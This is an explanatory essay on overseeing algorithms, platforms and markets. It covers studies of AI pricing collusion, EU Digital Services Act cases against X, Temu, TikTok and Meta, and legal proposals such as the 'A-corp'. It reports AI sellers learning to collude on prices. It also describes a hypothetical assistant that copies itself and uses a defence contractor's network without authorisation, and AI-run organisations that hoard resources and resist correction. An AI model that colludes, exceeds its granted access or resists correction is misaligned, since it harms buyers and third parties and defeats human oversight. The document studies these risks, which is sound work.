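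Trading programs can learn something similar. Fish and colleagues cite research by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which speculators' Q-learning programs kept their profits above the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible explanation that involves no threats, which is that the programs stop experimenting too soon to learn that competing harder would be more profitable.

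A rule against agreements doesn't cover any of these cases. A prosecutor who obtained every message and instruction would find only an order to make money, which is legal. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs somebody who understands its pricing technology. That standard is hard to meet for a company using a language model, because even the model's developers can't fully explain why it chose a price.

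### Do laboratory results carry over?

Most of these experiments have only two sellers, often running identical software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ or there are more of them. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download, and varied how far ahead each seller had to plan and whether it could see its rival's past prices.

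| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The objection is good for markets with many sellers and varied software, but weaker for a town with three petrol stations, since three sellers kept prices higher than two did. Using models of different sizes didn't help buyers either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

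*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research by Stephanie Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which suggests that pricing software can learn to collude outside the laboratory. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or cut costs, a single adopter should have gained too. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing behaviour which stations had adopted the software.

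### Acting on partial knowledge

People have often prevented harm without fully understanding the system that caused it. The American court that upheld limits on lead needed evidence of danger, and the exchange that paused the E-mini needed to detect that orders were about to push the price too far. Keppo and colleagues argue that an overseer of pricing software can look at prices without explaining the reasoning behind them, since buyers lose the same amount whatever the reasoning. In their experiments, prices fell when one seller had less information about the other, which suggests limiting the information sellers have about each other. The US Justice Department targeted information sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents.

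People who only partly understand a system are more likely to reduce its harm if they have a reason to. In early 2021, Narayanan reports, Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained software to recognise similar ones. Moving such posts down the feed suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and the company used a weaker version instead. Its staff didn't know exactly why the posts spread, but they knew enough to reduce them further than the company chose to.

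Changes made with partial knowledge can also make things worse. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and news outlets. It gave sharing a post 30 times the weight of liking it. In 2019 the company realised that posts that spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the weight of a share to 1.5 times that of a like but kept a high weight for comments. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he says nobody outside the company can be sure.

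China's regulators knew that pauses in trading could calm a market, and introduced their own at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day (BOFIT, 2016). After a 5% fall, anyone who wanted to sell therefore had reason to do so quickly, before a 7% fall ended trading. On 7 January, trading stopped for the day within half an hour of opening, the second early close that week.

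The regulator said the rule was not the main reason for the fall but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. Some economists who later studied the trading data found no sign that prices had accelerated towards the limits, so the cause of this crash is in dispute as well. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of the crash, after four days of trading, without first establishing the cause. Facebook had taken about two years to cut the weight for sharing.

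## Oversight that does not depend on settling whether the system is an agent

China's regulator suspended its trading rule before anyone knew what had caused the crash. Overseers can often act in a similar way without settling whether a system is an agent, provided they know what each remedy assumes. They can hold an agent to account with fines, lawsuits or duties on directors. They can change what the mechanism rewards or how it works. They can also limit the effects with a cap, a halt or a ban.

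Holding a target to account works only if it can register a penalty and adjust to it, which requires agency in the predictive sense but not a conscience. Suppose a design feature earns a platform €1 billion a year, and managers think a regulator will need three years to reach a decision and has an even chance of winning. The feature will have earned €3 billion by then, so the fine has to be above €6 billion before dropping the feature looks cheaper. Managers can treat a smaller fine as a running cost and keep the feature. If the target isn't a single agent, even a large fine may not help. When the heater company's regional managers each do as they please, a penalty paid by head office may change nothing in the warehouses.

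Treating the company as the culprit can also shield the people who run it. Shareholders bear the cost of the fine, and the manager who chose the feature may have left with a bonus. That is a good reason not to fine only the company, and a regulator can often pursue individuals as well. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that warns them of serious legal risks. A board that made no such effort can't plead ignorance as easily as the Australian bankers did.

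To change part of a system, an overseer needs to know roughly what that part does, and the change has to last. An engineer can reduce the weight a feed's ranking gives to replies without deciding whether the feed has motives. But an overseer who treats the system only as a mechanism may count each change as a success and miss that the company has regained the lost attention through notifications. It is therefore worth measuring the result the company is paid for, in this case users' attention, as well as the part the regulator changed.

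Limiting a system's effects requires the fewest assumptions about whether it is an agent. A trading halt stops a frightened trader and a badly written program equally well. But the overseer must be able to measure the effect and find somewhere to apply the limit. People also plan around limits, as sellers may have done in China and landlords did under rent control. A limit also leaves the cause of the harm in place, so the harm may return as soon as the limit ends.

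| | Company | Feed | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an agent to account | Fine or sue the company; penalise directors who failed to monitor it | Fine the company that runs it, since the software can't pay | Fine individual traders, landlords or colleges, since the market can't be a defendant |
| Alter the mechanism | Change bonuses, voting rules or complaints procedures | Change the weights, the data it uses or the default settings | Tax the harm, or limit what sellers know about each other |
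| Limit the effects | Recall a product or cap emissions | Require screen-time breaks or set a minimum age | Cap prices or loans; pause trading |
| If the overseer is wrong about agency | A company treated as a mechanism finds another route to its goal; one treated as a single agent may make promises its staff ignore | Blaming the algorithm lets the people who set its weights escape | Appeals to the market reach nobody; rules that assume fixed behaviour fail when traders adapt |

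### How the Digital Services Act works

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines all three approaches. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Steve Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these rules. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

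Each company must look for "systemic risks" from the design of its service, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or users' mental health. The company must then take steps to reduce the risks it finds, and pay an independent auditor to check that it is following the rules. It must also explain its algorithms to regulators, offer at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, keep a public archive of advertisements, and give researchers access to data.

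None of these duties depends on what the company wanted. A risk counts whether it is an accident, something managers tolerated or something they planned. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so it does not have to prove intent.

The Act still assumes some agency, because its threat of fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover makes sense only if companies respond to threats. It also asks a company to look for harms even though finding them may lose it money. Audits and access to data are supposed to compensate for this conflict of interest. Access could be especially valuable if it covered the posts that a feed left out. But EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* reports that in October 2025 the Commission provisionally concluded that neither TikTok nor Meta was giving researchers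 adequate access.

A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. Libertatea's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile privind publicitatea digitală* reports that the Commission closed one case after TikTok agreed not to introduce reward features in the simplified version of its app launched in France and Spain. Banning a platform is much harder. According to Peers, the platform essentially has to have refused to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

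### The fines on X and Temu

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes three breaches. X sold the blue ticks that Twitter had used to mark accounts whose owners it had confirmed, its archive of advertisements was inaccessible, and it restricted researchers' access to public data. The Commission calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a tick. It could establish all this from X's design and procedures, without proving that anybody at X wanted to deceive users.

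The Commission addressed its decision to X's European company, two parent companies and Elon Musk. It presumed, as competition law does, that a company controls any company it wholly owns unless it can show otherwise, and it found that Musk controlled the companies at the top as their majority shareholder. This partly answers the worry about shielding people, because an owner can't use a chain of companies to avoid responsibility. But control is better evidence of who could have stopped a practice than of who was to blame for it. The approach is also much easier to apply to a dominant owner than to a manager in a company with thousands of small shareholders.

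The public had trouble checking the Commission's reasoning. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, recounts that his organisation asked for the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it first. The Commission had withheld it partly because it feared companies would become less willing to cooperate. They might, but secrecy also makes it harder for other platforms to learn what the rules require.

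The fine on X was about deception and transparency, but in May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for assessing its risks badly. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that an independent organisation had bought products from the site for the Commission. Many of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained harmful chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission could compare these results with Temu's assessment and conclude that Temu had underestimated the danger. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its 2024 assessment, not its current systems.

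### The findings on TikTok and Meta

A feed is harder to test than a phone charger. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, criticises infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. In Anews' *European Union tells TikTok to change addictive design* (2026), a Commission spokesman said 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok. The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks, so the Commission can act without proof of harm, which long hours alone don't provide.

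On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Meta. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that users can easily dismiss the apps' time-management tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers, and that parental controls work only if parents have the time and technical skill to use them. CNN's Clare Duffy, in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, quotes Meta's reply that its Teen Accounts let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day. She also cites research from New York University and Northeastern University that found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard for them to find. Meta said that its time reminders worked as intended, because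 they were only reminders. Both sides could be right, since a reminder can work as intended without changing how long anyone scrolls.

The Commission's second set of findings on TikTok's design, dated 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about weight loss or sadness gets more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something.

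Suppose a platform scores videos with a formula that adds one point for each second somebody watches and subtracts ten points if they press "not interested". A girl watches a diet video for 30 seconds because it upsets her, then presses the button. The video scores 20, so the platform shows her another diet video. If the formula ignored viewing time, the score would be minus 10.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time in this way. That would help the girl in the example, but many users never press the button, and TikTok would have to learn about them from something else. YouTube adopted watch time to get rid of misleading thumbnails, and going back to clicks could bring them back. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, which might catch such a problem.

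The Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026) includes TikTok's reply to the November findings. The table lists what the Commission asked for in each case and how the company responded.

| Findings in 2026 | Changes the Commission wants | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks (including at night) and adapt the recommendations | "Categorically false and entirely meritless" |
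| Meta, 10 July | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make recommendations less engagement-oriented | The findings don't take proper account of what it has done to protect teenagers |
| TikTok, 6 November | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

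All three sets of findings were still preliminary in early December 2026. The companies can reply in writing before the Commission makes a final decision, and they can go to court if it rules against them. Duffy reports that the maximum fine for Meta would be more than $12 billion. A fine that large would deter the platform in the example at the start of this section, but one the size of Temu's would not.

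### A risk that stayed the same for four years

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings against Meta about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports that people in the EU had seen millions of these adverts billions of times. Some used AI to imitate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had appeared in all of Meta's first four annual risk assessments and stayed largely unchanged. The Commission thinks Meta should verify advertisers' identities, make it easier to report large numbers of suspected scams, and warn banks and other trusted organisations early.

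This case shows a danger of treating a platform as a mechanism. An overseer who finds the same fault four years running may only look for a better repair, as an engineer would with a machine, when they also need to ask whether someone has a reason to leave the fault alone. Scammers pay for their advertisements, so Meta may lose revenue by removing the ads. But scammers also change their methods when Meta catches them, so the risk could have stayed the same even if Meta was trying hard to reduce it.

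The Commission can't tell from the four assessments alone which explanation is right. If Meta's managers rejected a measure that had worked in a trial because it cost too much revenue, that would be good evidence that the company was resisting correction. If Meta adopted each promising measure and scammers got round it within weeks, the Commission would do better to concentrate on the scammers and the banks that handle their money. The Commission can require identity checks without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know before deciding how closely to watch what Meta does next.

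### Vague duties and slow decisions

Rules that don't require proof of motive can still be hard to obey if they are vague about harm. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the EU's Digital Services Act never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay and doesn't define addictive design. He doubts that Meta could have worked out from a duty to reduce "systemic risks" that it had to turn off autoplay by default. European law allows penalties only under rules clear enough for people to foresee how they will apply, so he expects the courts to take this objection seriously.

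Alaphilippe notes that when X also complained that it needed more guidance, the Commission replied that companies could follow the Act as it stood. That reply fits X's case, because X broke specific rules about deception, advertising archives and access to data. Morgan's criticism is stronger when applied to the demand that Meta disable autoplay, which rests on a much more general duty. He proposes that the Commission consult the public and publish guidelines on addictive design, as it already has on protecting minors.

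Allies of President Trump in Congress also complain that the Commission is using the Act to restrict political speech. This objection is weak against a rule on autoplay, which would apply whatever a video was about. It is more reasonable against rules that require the Commission to judge which content is harmful, as the November findings on weight-loss videos do.

In the case against X, about 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. At that pace, final decisions on the design of TikTok and Meta would come between July 2027 and April 2028, and appeals could add years. Morgan thinks the Commission is mainly trying to persuade the companies to negotiate. A settlement could change the feeds sooner than a court case, but the public would see less of the process, and it would not establish whether the law required the change.

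### Has any of this reduced harm?

The Commission hasn't yet ordered TikTok or Meta to make these design changes, so nobody can compare users' well-being before and after an order. Temu may provide the first test. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan, under which Temu must use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk from illegal products. An interim assessment is due within four months. The assessment would be more convincing if independent testers bought chargers and toys again, because Temu has an interest in choosing metrics that make it look good.

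The better evidence so far comes from changes made outside the Act, such as the experiment that moved antidemocratic posts down people's feeds and X's change to the weight it gives replies. Both suggest that an overseer can reduce a particular harm by changing a ranking formula. They don't show that turning off autoplay would make teenagers happier.

A trial could test that, but it would need a lot of people. Suppose turning off autoplay improves teenagers' mental health by 0.06 standard deviations, about as much as leaving Facebook for several weeks improved adults' emotional state. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about

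$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

teenagers in each of two groups. TikTok or Meta could run a trial that size easily, while most university researchers would struggle. The trial should also randomise whole schools, because teenagers influence one another, and that would require even more participants. If the Commission does order the change, it could ask the companies to introduce it in different places at different times and give researchers the data.

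### Aligned with whom?

A system can be aligned even if it has no clear motive. The alternative feed that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built for X fitted users' values better without having any values of its own. Alignment requires something that people can adjust and a decision about whose interests count.

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), economists Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if they are consistent with those of society, taking into account everybody it affects. In their example, Mark builds a feed to maximise engagement and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the feed has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns about the polarisation and carries on, the feed is doing what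 he wants and the failure is one of social alignment.

The software and its effects are the same whether Mark is dismayed by them or indifferent. His motive matters for choosing a remedy, because he needs better engineering if he is dismayed and a law or a tax if he is indifferent. An overseer who can't tell which he is could offer help first and see whether he uses it. If he doesn't, the overseer can move on to penalties without settling what he intended.

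For a company, direct alignment means serving whoever runs it, or perhaps its shareholders. Serving them can conflict with social alignment, as Captain Cook College showed. A market has no operator, so only social alignment makes sense for it, and people have to pursue that by changing its rules.

In Korinek and Balwit's account, social alignment fails mainly because of externalities, which are effects on people who didn't agree to them and aren't compensated for them. A tax can make the operator take these effects into account. Suppose the first extra half-hour of scrolling each day earns a platform 6 cents per user and does 2 cents' worth of harm to the user's family. The second earns 5 cents and does 4 cents' worth of harm, and the third earns 4 cents and does 9 cents' worth.

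Without any rule, the platform encourages all three half-hours of extra scrolling. It earns 15 cents and does 15 cents' worth of harm, so society gains nothing. Society would also gain nothing from a ban on all extra scrolling. A tax equal to the harm would make the platform stop after the second half-hour, when it has earned 11 cents and done 6 cents' worth of harm, for a net gain of 5 cents. The tax would have this effect whether or not the platform cares about families. But somebody has to measure the harm to set the tax, and researchers still disagree about how much there is. Korinek and Balwit accept that some uses of AI, such as many forms of mass surveillance, may be harmful enough to ban.

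People may also disagree about what they want. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method short of dictatorship can combine people's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking of every option. The heater company's board faced a similar problem. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose aligning systems only with preferences that people broadly share, such as saving lives, and leaving the rest to politics or individual choice. This gives a regulator fairly clear guidance about toys that choke babies, but much less about how many videos a 15-year-old should watch.

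Korinek and Balwit argue that society should impose some rules directly on AI systems as well as on the people who operate them. For example, a lender's algorithm has to decide without bias, whatever the lender's motives. Such a rule can be easier to enforce than one on people, because an inspector can run thousands of loan applications through an algorithm and change only the applicant's race, which nobody could do with a human loan officer. A social media feed would be harder to test, because its effects depend on how people respond over months.

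### Moral machines or somebody to pay

List has proposed that an autonomous AI system should be allowed in high-stakes settings only if it meets at least one of two conditions. Either engineers must build it to function as a moral agent, not merely one that pursues goals, or an arrangement must transfer liability to somebody else.

Suppose a hospital wants software to set drug doses without a doctor's approval. Under List's proposal, either the hospital could show that the software qualifies as a moral agent, or the manufacturer could agree beforehand to pay for any harm. The second option looks much easier, because a regulator can read a contract and check that the manufacturer has insurance. It would be hard to tell whether software responds to moral reasons or has only learned to talk about them.

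Moral agency alone might also leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. Software that deserves blame still has no money unless the law lets it own some, and its makers could cite its moral competence as a reason not to blame them. Requiring a transfer of liability would therefore be safer, even for systems that pass a moral test. This would also give the manufacturer a reason to keep checking the software after the sale.

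List's condition is less useful for systems already in operation. People designed and launched feeds long before anyone proposed such a rule, and a regulator would have to decide whether a small risk to millions of people counts as high stakes. A company could accept liability for its feed, but no one can accept it for a whole market.

### A corporation run by software

Transferring liability works only if people can tell whose system caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and no company accepts that its system authorised the connection.

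They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a person whom a court could hold responsible, from "thick" identity, which separates AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the right one. They think courts will need both, because the owner of an AI agent often can't predict or monitor everything it does. They compare this with a supermarket chain whose employee commits murder. It may be right to hold the chain liable if it could have prevented the murder, but it would be absurd if the law could never hold the employee liable.

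One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a corporation that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would count in law only if they carried a secure digital certificate, which courts could trace to the human owners. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its AI systems need. If the manager gave too much authority to a system with different goals, that system might spend the money on its own projects. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to choose and check their subordinates carefully, and expect A-corps that don't to run out of resources. Whether or not their systems are conscious, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents, and would avoid breaking the law because damages would leave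 them less to spend on their goals.

This proposal would create agents where there might otherwise be only a loose collection of programs. That suits a court, which needs a defendant that responds to penalties. But an organisation that guards its resources and keeps out anyone who disagrees with its goals could be hard to correct. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually see danger in the tendency of goal-seeking systems to acquire resources, but they want to use it as leverage. That seems reasonable as long as courts can still take the resources away.

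The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, because he thought criminals would benefit most from such businesses. The businesses might also move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can require them to register before they get access to things that are hard to do without, such as American customers or computing power. This would probably stop a large firm from ignoring the rules, but a small fraud might still avoid registering because it needs few customers and little computing power.

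An A-corp with little money would be hard to deter too. If it owns $10 million and has a 30% chance of getting caught, its expected loss is at most $3 million, so a harmful scheme that earns more than that is worth the risk, however much damage it does. A law could require each A-corp to carry insurance or deposit money in proportion to the harm it might cause, which would amount to the liability transfer that List proposes. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold the human owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Without that rule, people could put a small sum into an A-corp, collect the profits from its risky schemes and leave its victims to sue a company that can't pay them.
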